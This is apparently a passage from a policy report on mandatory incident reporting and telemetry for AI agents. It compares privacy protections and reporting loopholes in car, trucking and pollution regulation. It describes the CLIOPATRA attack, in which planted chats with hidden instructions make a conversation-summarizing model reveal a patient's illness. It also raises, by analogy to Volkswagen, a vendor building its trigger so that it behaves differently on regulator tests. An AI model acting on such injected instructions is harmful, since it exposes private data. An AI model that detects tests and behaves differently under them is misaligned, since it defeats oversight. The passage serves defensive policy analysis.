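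A trace reveals far more than a few seconds of crash data. Besides patients' names and bills, the dental clinics' trace might include the password the agent found and an email in which a patient tells the receptionist she is pregnant. That patient never used the agent and may not know it exists. A trace from a private person's agent might include questions about a rash, a draft letter to a divorce lawyer and a year of messages from friends.

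Traces from real use can include passwords. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched the logs of 45 coding-agent sessions, apparently from one developer's work, and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of them. Many of the 1,326 affected records were probably repeats or false matches, since the most reliable patterns found only five distinct keys, but one working key would be enough for a thief.

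### Too much collection, reuse and theft

The first danger is that the authority learns too much. In the earlier example, if the harness sent the full trace of every run that the single-stage classifier flagged, the authority would receive about 100,000 traces a day, nearly all of them records of people's ordinary activities.

Data collected for safety may also be used for other purposes. The police might ask for it, a competitor might file a public-records request, or a lawyer in a custody dispute might subpoena what a parent told an agent about drinking. Someone might also steal the stored data, which would be an unusually good target because the passwords in it would open other systems.

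These dangers need different protections. Encryption helps against thieves but doesn't stop an authority from sharing what it can read, and a ban on sharing won't stop thieves. Collecting less data helps with all of these dangers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limits on purpose, access and retention, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. Lawmakers have already tried most of these ideas on cars and trucks.

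### Europe's automatic emergency call

The EU's eCall system is the best example of a telemetry mandate that protects privacy. Since March 2018, new types of car have had to include a device that calls the emergency number 112 after a severe crash. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* (2015) prohibits access to the data from outside the device before a call starts, and requires manufacturers to ensure that nobody can use the device to track the car constantly. China's national platform, by contrast, collects data from electric vehicles as they drive.

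The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/78* (2017) lists what the device may process:

- the vehicle identification number
- the type of vehicle and its fuel or power source
- its last three locations and direction of travel
- a log of the automatic activation, with the time

A car's eCall device sends its data to the emergency call center, which may use it only to handle the emergency. The device continuously overwrites old locations, and it must delete its activity log within 13 hours of the call. Manufacturers must keep eCall's personal data separate from any commercial service in the car, and such a service needs the owner's explicit consent.

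An AI mandate could copy the short list of fields and the rule that no data is sent until the trigger fires, but the trigger itself is harder to copy. A crash sensor responds to a physical shock, so it works without information about where the driver was going or why. An agent's trigger may have to read the user's instructions to tell an authorized deletion from an unauthorized one.

Rescuers also need very little information, and only briefly, whereas an investigation can take months. The notice in the clinics' example kept the full trace available for six months. Even for cars, eCall's fields wouldn't be enough for a report under the Order, because they don't show whether driver assistance was on.

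### Truckers' electronic logs

In the United States, the closest precedent is the electronic logging device, which records how long truckers drive. Drivers had kept these records on paper for decades and often falsified them. In 2012, Congress ordered a switch to devices linked to the engine. A drivers' association challenged the resulting rule as an unconstitutional search, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. US Department of Transportation* (Judge Hamilton, 2016). The ruling became final when the Supreme Court declined the case in June 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

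The device records the time, mileage, driver's identity and similar facts when the engine starts, when the driver's duty status changes, and once an hour while driving. It records the truck's location only to within a mile. Drivers and trucking companies, not the agency, keep the records, and officials inspect them without a warrant at the roadside or during audits.

The drivers also argued that the device wasn't automatic enough, because it relied on them to enter some of their work, such as loading. Hamilton replied that a fully automatic device might require constant video or body sensors, which would be "breathtakingly invasive". An AI mandate faces the same tension, because a system that relies less on people to report what happened has to monitor more.

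The court held that any search under the rule would be reasonable, without deciding whether the rule involved one. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and the court relied on an exception for "pervasively regulated" industries. To decide whether an industry qualifies, judges look at how long and how thoroughly the government has regulated it, and how dangerous the work is. Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since 1935.

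AI agents probably wouldn't fall under the warrant exception for closely regulated industries today. The Supreme Court has recognized that exception for liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards but not for hotels, and an agent that books flights or tidies databases seems closer to a hotel than to a gun dealer. The electronic logging rule for truckers was also modest because it mostly replaced a record they already had to keep, whereas people have never had to log for the government what they ask a bookkeeper to do.

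Still, the ruling is a useful argument for leaving records with companies. Courts may also insist on protections against misuse by employers as well as by the state. The same court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 2011 because the agency hadn't ensured that trucking companies wouldn't use the devices to harass drivers. A clinic could similarly use incident traces to watch how its receptionists work.

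### Whose data is it?

Congress addressed this question for cars in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, under which data in an event data recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner, or to the lessee if the vehicle is leased. *Senate Report 114-147* describes broad conditions under which others could retrieve the data, for purposes such as court proceedings, investigations and traffic safety research. The law firm Hirst Applegate notes that consent to retrieval must be written, electronic or recorded on audio, and may come from "an owner", who need not have owned the car at the time of the crash.

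Ownership is a poor way to decide who may release an agent's trace. The clinics paid for the job, the harness vendor stores the trace, and much of the private information concerns patients. If the clinics owned the trace, they could give investigators the pregnant patient's email without asking her. They could also refuse to release evidence of their carelessness with passwords. Giving every patient a veto would protect patients better, but one refusal could block an investigation.

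The act also covers data that the recorder retains, which suits telemetry poorly because a system that reports automatically may already have sent the data by the time anyone asks for consent. A law for agents would do better to regulate who may open a trace and what they may do with it, regardless of who owns it.

### When a government asks for everything

A 2018 New York City law would have collected business records in bulk by requiring Airbnb and similar platforms to report every short-term rental in the city each month, including the host's name, address, phone number and email, the number of nights, and the fees. The city wanted to find illegal rentals. In January 2019, federal Judge Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect, finding in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment.

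Engelmayer objected to the scale of the demand and to the lack of any neutral review before the platforms had to hand over the data. In 2016, the law would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. The city had issued only 15 targeted subpoenas to the two platforms in the case, so it hadn't shown that narrower demands were inadequate. He worried that the same logic would let a city demand every patient's medical records each month to look for billing fraud.

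Reported data could also spread easily under the law. It put no limit on sharing with criminal investigators, and the city admitted that public-records law would apply to the reports, though it said it would try to withhold the most sensitive details.

An AI mandate could be much narrower because it would cover only flagged runs, but how much narrower depends on the trigger. Sending 100,000 full traces a day, nearly all of them harmless, would resemble New York's law, even though a computer had flagged each one. Sending 158 short notices, as in the version with two stages of review and a list of risky actions, would be much easier to defend. The authority could then subpoena any full trace it wanted, and the company could challenge the subpoena before paying any penalty, which is the kind of review Engelmayer found missing.

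This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and it protects users only indirectly, because it rests on the platforms' own interest in keeping their records private. Engelmayer noted that people who hand data to a company may have a weaker claim when the company discloses it. If AI developers cooperated willingly, as some might in exchange for leniency, their users couldn't rely on this argument.

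### Removing names without removing the evidence

Ordinary redaction can remove useful evidence while leaving information that identifies people. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), using simulated workflows with invented customers. In one case, a workflow should have produced 64 records for customer A but instead produced 16 for customer B. A redaction tool replaced both customers' identifiers with placeholders, so the repair program could no longer detect the mismatch. But the tool left A's email address in encoded form in a notification, where an attacker could read it.

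The researchers also tried two ways to remove the names while still allowing the comparison. In the first, the software exporting the trace checked the records itself and reported only that none belonged to the requested customer. In the second, it replaced each name with a pseudonym that stayed the same throughout one run.

| What the recipient gets | Faulty runs with correct output after attempted repair (of 210) | Runs that directly exposed the customer (of 240) |
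|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 210 | 240 |
| Trace with identifying patterns redacted | 140 | 163 |
| Trace with identifying fields removed | 140 | 226 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Results of comparisons | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

These results are encouraging, but the researchers searched for the same kinds of identifier that they had designed the pseudonyms to replace. Comparisons are also limited to questions that someone anticipated. A separately written repair program succeeded in all 42 faulty cases with pseudonyms but only 39 with comparisons. Investigators of a new kind of failure would probably do worse, because they wouldn't know beforehand what to compare.

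Numbers in a report can also identify people. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever form of redaction the researchers used. Removing a few counts from the comparison results stopped this attack without reducing the original program's repairs.

The sample notice for the clinics has the same flaw. It gives no names, but it includes the exact number of records lost, 18,240, which a former bookkeeper might recognize. An authority would learn nearly as much about the incident from a range, such as "between 10,000 and 100,000". The notice could also omit the database's name, "billing_test", since only the word "test" matters.

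Redaction works best before anything is stored. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype keeps only approved fields and replaces anything that looks like a password before writing to its log. The log contained no messages or command text, and a search for passwords found none. Such a log could show that an agent changed a file and whether a test followed, but probably not why the clinics' agent thought it had permission to delete a database.

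Keeping the full trace with the harness vendor for a limited time, and opening it only with a court order or valid consent, would keep most private data away from the authority. But people other than investigators could still get a stored trace. A divorce lawyer could try to subpoena it, and a thief could steal it. That is a good reason to delete traces of false alarms quickly instead of keeping every frozen trace for six months.

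### Summaries of many conversations

An authority may not need individual traces to learn which failures are common. Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, analyzes large numbers of conversations without showing them to researchers. One model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar answers and drops any group that is too small. Another model then writes a short description of each remaining group, and in the original design a further model checks the description for private information. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might still get through if several steps fail together.

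For incident reporting, Clio might produce the finding "agents mistake live databases for test databases", with a count, which would be enough to warn developers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations this way. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

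However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) successfully attacked a copy of Clio that they ran. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. The attacker submits 49 chats containing the same details, so that the system groups them with the patient's chat and the group reaches the minimum size of 50. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions to name the illness in the group's description.

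With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the best attack identified the illness of 39 out of 100 invented patients, compared with 22 for guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious version answered for 17 patients and was right every time. The attack got much harder as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats, the cautious version worked on 2 percent of patients, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

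Anthropic considers this attack impractical against its research data because outsiders don't know when it will sample conversations and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from a huge number. That is a reasonable defense of the trial, but a mandatory incident database would collect every flagged event, so an attacker could get chats in by setting off the trigger. At 158 notices a day, the database would also receive only about 58,000 a year, few enough for the attack to matter.

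Summaries can also be inaccurate. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. It also warns that Claude's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems. An authority shouldn't order a recall based on such a summary without looking at some of the original traces.

### Adding noise

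Randomized response gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy instead of relying on a model's discretion. Suppose 100,000 businesses use the same harness, and each copy must answer one question every month: did the agent delete live data? The harness flips a virtual coin. On heads, it answers truthfully. On tails, it flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever happened.

If 2,000 businesses had an incident, the authority should expect roughly these answers:

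| What happened | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted live data | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| No such deletion | 24,500 | 73,500 | 98,000 |
| Total | 26,000 | 74,000 | 100,000 |

If nothing had gone wrong, the coins alone would produce about 25,000 "yes" answers. The authority subtracts 25,000 from the 26,000 it received and doubles the result, because each incident adds only half a "yes" on average. This gives an estimate of 2,000 incidents, which matches the true number. Because the coin flips are random, the estimate would not always be exact, but it would usually be within about 540 of the true number.

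A "yes" from the clinics is very weak evidence that they had an incident, because only 1,500 of the 26,000 businesses that answered "yes" had one, or about 6 percent. Nobody could use the answer against the clinics in court, and a thief would learn very little from it.

For the same reason, the answers are useless for investigating the clinics' incident. An investigator who contacted every business that answered "yes" would waste 94 percent of the calls and still miss 500 incidents. Even when a "yes" was correct, the investigator would have no trace to examine.

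The method also detects rare events poorly. If only 300 of the 100,000 businesses had lost data, the expected number of "yes" answers would be 25,150. Chance would push the count that high about one month in seven even if nobody had lost anything. An authority ought to find a pattern like 300 small businesses affected by the same defect, but this method would probably not reveal it for months.

Randomized response is a simple form of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Here the limit is a factor of three, because a harness with an incident is three times as likely to answer "yes" as one without. *Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes how Google has since used it to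 study requests for AI images. Differential privacy would be a stronger basis for public statistics than Clio's layers of filtering. But any system that reliably hides one person's data also hides an incident that happened only once.

### What the GDPR would require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would allow a carefully designed mandate. It requires a legal basis for sending personal data. For eCall, which contacts emergency services after a serious car crash, the Commission relied on the need to protect people's vital interests. That basis wouldn't cover an incident in which an AI deleted invoices. An AI mandate would more naturally rely on a legal duty to report, which must come from EU law or the law of an EU member state. An American statute therefore couldn't by itself justify sending a Belgian clinic's personal data to Washington.

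The mandate would have to state its purpose, limit collection to the data that purpose requires, and limit how long anyone keeps it. Health information gets extra protection, so a law that required routine collection of patients' records would need a substantial public interest and specific safeguards. Companies would probably have to assess the risks before they started using such a system. If someone stole the traces, the company holding them would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

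Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but the standard for anonymity is high. Anthropic's appendix summarizes draft EU guidelines with three tests: nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. The clinics' notice might fail even though it contains no names, because it records that a user approved the task at 13:58, and the clinics' staff would know who was at the desk. Pseudonyms usually don't solve this, because whoever holds the key can reverse them.

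A mandate would fit these rules quite well if it required a short notice first and a separate legal step to obtain the full trace. It would also need to define each company's duties clearly. The harness vendor normally handles patients' data on the clinics' instructions, but a mandate would require it to send some of that data on the government's instructions.

### Would any safeguards be enough?

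A civil libertarian could accept all these protections and still oppose a mandate, because even a tiny notice requires the trigger to examine everything the agent does. eCall is inactive until a crash, whereas a classifier for agents processes users' requests all day. The government would be ordering companies to inspect people's private affairs continuously, on the promise that it would receive reports about only a few of them.

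The promise could also change, because once every agent contains such a trigger, a software update is enough to make it look for something new. A government could start by looking for deleted databases and later look for people who ask about abortion pills or employers who pay undocumented workers. Legal limits may not hold, either. The rule that officials may use truckers' logs only to enforce limits on driving hours rests partly on an agency memorandum, which is easier to rewrite than a statute. Electronic storage has also removed the protection that the cost of copying paper once gave people. Before it, demanding every customer's records each month would have been unthinkable, according to a passage that the privacy group EPIC highlighted in *Federal Court* (2019).

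People might also stop asking agents for help with sensitive problems, even if no report about them was sent. Consent wouldn't fix this. New York's law let platforms treat continued use of their service as consent, and Engelmayer wasn't prepared to reject that. Also, a patient mentioned in the clinics' files wouldn't have been asked for consent.

The usual reply to privacy objections, that developers already monitor agents on their own servers, applies only to hosted agents. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows how much developers can examine there without a mandate. But some customers now choose hosted services that keep no data, and a mandate might end that choice. For agents on private computers, a mandate would create monitoring where there had been none.

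The civil-liberties case is convincing against sending full traces to a government by default and against compulsory monitoring of private computers. It is weaker against short notices from hosted agents, especially if a statute lists the triggers and legislators must vote to add new ones. The law could also limit triggers to specific actions, such as deletions and payments, which software can detect without reading anyone's messages. But in the earlier example, 200,000 runs a day included such an action, and only 80 of those were incidents. A trigger based on these actions alone would send the authority about 2,500 notices for every real incident.

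## Can companies game the reporting thresholds?

Companies can game reporting thresholds in at least six ways, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. One robotaxi company has admitted leaving the worst part of a crash out of its report, and NHTSA has been asking Tesla why it filed more than a hundred reports months after the crashes. The biggest loophole is that a company that never looks for incidents usually has no duty to report them, so it can avoid reporting without being dishonest.

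| Method | Evidence | What the Order does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting the data | Gaps documented, intent unproven | Almost nothing, since the duty starts at notice |
| Switching the system off before impact | Late switch-offs documented, intent unproven | Counts crashes up to 30 seconds after the switch-off |
| Estimating damage just under the line | Only possible | Sets a low line and ignores damage in serious crashes |
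| Reclassifying the event | Disputed cases | Counts allegations the company doesn't believe |
| Reporting late | Long delays documented, cause under inquiry | Allows a fine for each day |
| Leaving facts out | Admitted | Requires a full narrative, with fines for omissions |

*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (Consumer Reports, 2025) accuses many companies of having "drastically underreported crashes". It is probably right about the extent of underreporting, but a carmaker whose telemetry has no crash signal may never have considered the Order when designing it. Intent matters less for designing a rule than for deciding whom to punish, because a dishonest company can exploit the same gap that an honest one falls into by accident.

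### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems cut off that part, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, whose narrative ended when the car first stopped. The ten-day report also left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement Cruise signed in September 2024, gives November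 3 as the date of the first report to mention it.

NHTSA had the full video on the day Cruise filed the first report, yet the report stayed wrong for a month. This suggests that telemetry would not stop false reporting by itself. The video did make the omission easy to prove once someone compared it with the report. A regulator that receives automatic records would need to compare them with company reports routinely, at least for the worst incidents.

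Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also admitted to providing a false record and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms of the three-year agreement. NHTSA didn't explain how it set the civil penalty. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, one report that stayed incomplete for 31 days and another for 23 would cost about $1.5 million, though the match may be a coincidence.

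These fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise more. California revoked its license, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). A state can impose this kind of penalty because it controls access to its roads, but no agency licenses AI agents in the same way.

The settlement also required Cruise to recheck its older reports, and the company added missing details about the automation's role to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Nobody would have looked at these reports again without the pedestrian case, so they are a small sign that incomplete narratives may be common in reports of minor crashes.

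For the next two years, Cruise had to report regularly to NHTSA on its mileage by zip code, its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations, including those that police hadn't ticketed. NHTSA evidently thought the mileage data would be useful, though it declines to collect such data from other companies.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla had been required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

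*Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter NHTSA sent in September, lists 123 potentially late reports. That is about 5 percent of the 2,439 Level 2 reports Tesla filed through the end of 2025.

Whether these reports broke the rules depends on when Tesla had notice. NHTSA asked about faulty communication modules in the cars, interruptions in telematics data, and failures of the software that searches Tesla's databases. Tesla may not have had notice if a module never sent the data, but it arguably did if the data reached its servers and a broken search failed to find it, because notice under the Order can come from inside the company.

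Tesla could argue that a record nobody has seen does not count as notice. NHTSA seems to have anticipated this, since it asked for the date the first Tesla employee learned of certain incidents. An AI law should specify in advance whether stored traces count as notice. A developer would have to search its traces if they count, but could otherwise keep millions of them without officially knowing what they contain.

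NHTSA has also asked Tesla about reclassification. In its September letter, it mentioned allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with driver assistance engaged and that Tesla may not have reported them, and it asked for a list of every such case. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA dropped the list and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry doesn't support. This request is narrower but still important, because a company with good telemetry may come to treat the lack of a sensor record as proof that a customer is wrong.

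The October letter also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The Independent had covered the crash under a headline about Tesla blaming a drunk driver instead of its self-driving software. Tesla may be right about the cause, but an allegation counts as notice even if the company disputes it.

Tesla's answers in the inquiry were first due on November 6, 2025, and the revised letter extended the deadline to November 21. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), which concerns a different Tesla investigation, shows that the deadline had since moved to January 16, 2026. NHTSA has announced no finding or penalty since then, so it remains unproven that Tesla delayed anything on purpose.

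Reporting delays can do harm even when they are unintentional. NHTSA reviewed a fatal crash from November 28, 2023, in its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash 212 days later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to the software that detects when glare or dust has degraded the cameras' view. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified.

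The reporting process may have drawn engineers' attention to the problem, or the company may have filed the report and begun the fix for the same reason. Either way, noticing the crash in December would probably have brought the fix forward by months. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which also reports that Tesla described "internal data and labeling limitations". The agency believes these could have led to underreporting.

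### Turning the system off in time

A rule that counted only crashes with the automation on at impact would miss those in which the driving system shut down just beforehand. In 2022, NHTSA found that in 16 crashes at emergency scenes and roadworks, Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than a second before the first impact, on average. That isn't evidence of cheating, since a system may hand over to the driver for ordinary engineering reasons when it meets something it can't handle.

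The Order's 30-second window makes switching the system off just before a crash nearly useless as a way to avoid reporting. A driver who takes over more than 30 seconds before impact usually has time to avoid the crash, so a company could evade the rule only by handing over control early enough to be fairly safe.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wants to shorten the window to five seconds, citing a newer version of the UN regulation on driver assistance that added a five-second look-back. If a car drifts toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel eight seconds before hitting it, the crash would count under the Order but not under the Alliance's proposal.

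Tesla already uses a five-second window in the safety figures it publishes for Full Self-Driving, according to a letter two Democratic senators sent to NHTSA, which Senator Markey's office (2026) released in June. The figures are marketing and don't affect what Tesla must report, but they show how the choice of window can change a safety record without any change in the driving. The size of the effect is unclear because nobody has published the number of crashes in which the system switched off between five and 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA should ask for this number before it considers shortening the window.

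### Estimating low

There is no documented case of a company estimating crash damage just under $1,000 to avoid a report. A robotaxi company would struggle to defend such a low estimate for its own car because, as the Alliance points out, even a small fender bender can easily cost more than that, especially on a vehicle with many sensors.

The method would work much better for AI agents, because a lost database has no equivalent of a body shop's repair estimate. If the dental clinics permanently lost nine days of invoices, the harness vendor might count $900 of staff time to recreate them, while the clinics might count $40,000 of bills they could no longer collect. With a $10,000 threshold, whoever makes the estimate decides whether the incident has to be reported.

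Statisticians often look for this kind of cheating by checking whether cases cluster just below the threshold. Incident reports alone can't show this if companies don't have to report cases below the threshold. The regulator would need repair bills from insurers or, for incidents involving AI agents, claims from customers who lost data. Where possible, it is simpler not to base the threshold on money. For example, the regulator could require a report whenever an agent deletes live data without authorization, whatever the data was worth.

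### California's disengagement reports

California has tried counting events short of a crash. Starting in 2015, it required companies that tested autonomous cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, meaning times when the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Journalists divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies.

A company's reported disengagement rate depends on which takeovers it decides were necessary. Suppose two companies have cars that drive equally well, and each company drives 100,000 miles, during which its drivers take over 200 times. If one decides that 150 of the takeovers were necessary for safety and the other decides that 20 were, the first reports a disengagement every 667 miles and the second reports one every 5,000.

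A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty suburban roads. Worse, a safety driver who knows that each takeover counts against the company might wait too long to take over. Waymo objected in 2020 that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities, and Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt made a similar argument in his essay *The Disengagement Myth*. Both companies objected despite ranking near the top. There is little evidence that companies manipulated the counts, but doing so was so easy that a good count meant little.

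Tesla told California's regulators that its city-driving software was a Level 2 system, which put it outside the rules for autonomous test vehicles. That classification is defensible because the driver had to supervise all the time. But it also meant that one of the largest road tests of automated driving in the state produced no disengagement reports.

AI companies will have similar choices about labels. A vendor might call its product an "assistant" if the law covers "agents", or describe an incident as a customer's configuration error. A rule that depends on what the software can do, such as delete files or send money, is harder to avoid this way than one that depends on a product category.

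### Why it can pay not to look

A simple model shows the problem with a duty that starts at notice. Let p be the chance that the regulator discovers an incident the company missed, F the fine for each missed incident, N the number of incidents the company would miss without detection, and C the cost of detecting and reporting them. If the law is its only motive, a company installs detection when

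p × F × N > C

Suppose a carmaker's vehicles have 500 reportable crashes a year, and it hears about 100 of them from customers and lawyers. Crash telemetry would reveal the other 400 and cost $2 million a year to run. Filing the extra 400 reports would cost about $101,000 a year, at NHTSA's estimate of $253 in labor per report. Those reports would also raise the yearly chance of a $40 million recall by five percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $2 million a year. Together, these costs make C about $4.1 million a year.

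| Rule | Missed crashes NHTSA discovers | Fine for each | Expected fines | Does telemetry pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty starts at notice | 40 of 400 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Duty to detect | 40 of 400 | $100,000 | $4 million | No, narrowly |
| Duty to detect, better cross-checks | 80 of 400 | $100,000 | $8 million | Yes |
| Duty to detect, higher fines | 40 of 400 | $250,000 | $10 million | Yes |

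In the first row, NHTSA discovers 40 crashes that the company missed but can't fine it for any of them. Raising the fine for late reports would change nothing, because a company that had no notice of a crash isn't late in reporting it. Better cross-checks wouldn't help either, because the fine would still be zero. Neither change matters until the law makes it a breach for a company to fail to look for crashes.

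About half of C is the expected cost of the recall. The public wants reports because they can lead to justified recalls, but a company that looks for problems has to pay for the recalls that result. It might therefore avoid looking even if the detection technology were free.

The model leaves out companies' other reasons for collecting crash data. Tesla built crash telemetry without any mandate, and companies want such data to improve their products, call for help after a crash and defend themselves in court. But they can do all of this without searching for everything the law covers. Ford's telemetry was good enough for its engineers but missed both fatal crashes.

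Reviewing old records can be feasible for a large company. In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that a keyword search for possible traffic violations had left 8,313 records for people to read, and that it could process about 300 a day. The resulting 28 days of work is a real burden, especially with other NHTSA requests due in the same weeks, but feasible for a company of Tesla's size. Checking each record as it arrived would have avoided the backlog.

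AI developers face a similar incentive, since the reporting deadline in California's SB 53 also starts only when a developer discovers an incident. A developer that reads its agents' traces will find embarrassing behavior and have a worse record than a competitor that keeps no traces.

### Lessons from pollution monitors

Environmental regulators have used automatic monitoring for much longer, and their experience suggests that companies and officials adjust their behavior to how they are monitored as well as to what the rule requires.

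Many US air-quality monitors once measured particle pollution only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that pollution near these monitors was about 1.6 percent higher on days when they weren't running. The gap is small, but it is hard to explain without strategic behavior, because weather doesn't follow a six-day schedule. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped to time the reductions in pollution.

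Companies still have an incentive to game the thresholds when monitoring is continuous rather than scheduled. China required coal plants to install smokestack monitors that reported their emissions, and in 2014 it tightened the limits on sulfur dioxide. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements. Both showed a decline where the new limits were moderate, but in the regions with the strictest limits, the monitors showed a large drop that the satellite data didn't confirm.

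Satellites measure all the sulfur dioxide above an area, including emissions from other factories, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that any particular plant cheated. Still, it appeared where plants had the most to gain from false readings. An AI developer that controls what triggers its own incident reports is in much the same position as a plant that runs its own smokestack monitor, so the regulator needs a source of data independent of the developer, as the satellites are of the plants.

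Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without tampering with the monitor. It programmed nearly 500,000 US diesel cars to detect an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The fraud began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. A harness vendor could similarly program its trigger to fire more readily on the regulator's test cases than on everyone else's work.

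### Making missing data expensive

Under the EPA's Part 75 rules, many power plants must measure their emissions continuously and hold an allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide. When a monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap with a substitute value, which rises as outages get longer or more frequent. If the plant could record zero instead, it would have an incentive to let the monitor fail.

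The last column below shows what an invented plant would have to record, in parts per million of sulfur dioxide:

| Share of hours with valid data | Length of outage | Substitute value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after | 210 |
| 95 percent or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 300 |
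| 90 to 95 percent | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after | 210 |
| 90 to 95 percent | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 340 |
| 80 to 90 percent | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 450 |
| Under 80 percent | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | 2,000 |

A reliable plant loses almost nothing from a brief monitor fault, but one whose monitor works only three-quarters of the time must use up allowances as though it had run at its dirtiest throughout the missing hours. The rule's main attraction is that the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the monitor on purpose. It does leave a small gap, because a plant with an otherwise excellent record could shut off its monitor during a two-hour spike and report the lower readings from the hours on either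 side.

An incident law could treat missing telemetry the same way. If a car capable of Level 2 driving crashed and its data was missing, the law could presume that the automation was on unless the maker showed otherwise. For agents, the law could presume that incidents occurred at the vendor's worst recent monthly rate. Suppose a vendor normally has two incidents per 100,000 runs but had six per 100,000 in its worst recent month. If its telemetry failed for a million runs, its record would show 60 presumed incidents instead of zero.

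This presumption would give companies a good reason to build telemetry that survives a crash or a network failure. It works better for penalties than for safety research, because a presumed incident has no cause that anyone can investigate, and counting it with the real ones would distort the statistics. The regulator should publish presumed incidents separately. The presumption would also penalize vendors whose customers keep no data for privacy reasons, unless the required record were small enough for those customers to accept.

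### Which remedies would work?

The least demanding remedy is the duty that Consumer Reports proposed for companies that can already receive data from their vehicles. In the model above, the carmaker with no telemetry would still face no fine, so the proposal makes most sense as a stopgap for existing products, alongside the telemetry that the NTSB wants in new Level 2 cars.

The best way to catch missing reports is to start from outside records and check whether each incident was reported. Electrek's matching starts from Tesla's reports, so it can't find a crash that Tesla never reported. NHTSA started from a news article when it asked why there was no report of the four deaths, which is more useful for enforcement.

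A systematic cross-check could begin with a random sample of police or insurance records. Suppose NHTSA picked 500 serious crashes of one maker's Level 2 cars and found that the automation had been on in 30 of them. If the maker had reported only 12 of the 30, its reporting rate would be about 40 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 25 to 58 percent. Even this rough figure would be much better than anything available now. But police forms rarely establish whether the automation was on, so the cars would need to record it even if they didn't transmit it. Cross-checks can therefore complement a recording requirement but can't replace one.

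For agents, the outside records would come from banks, database hosts and customers' complaints. These records would make it easier to detect a payment that a vendor left out of its reports than an agent's unauthorized reading of a private document, which may cause no visible loss.

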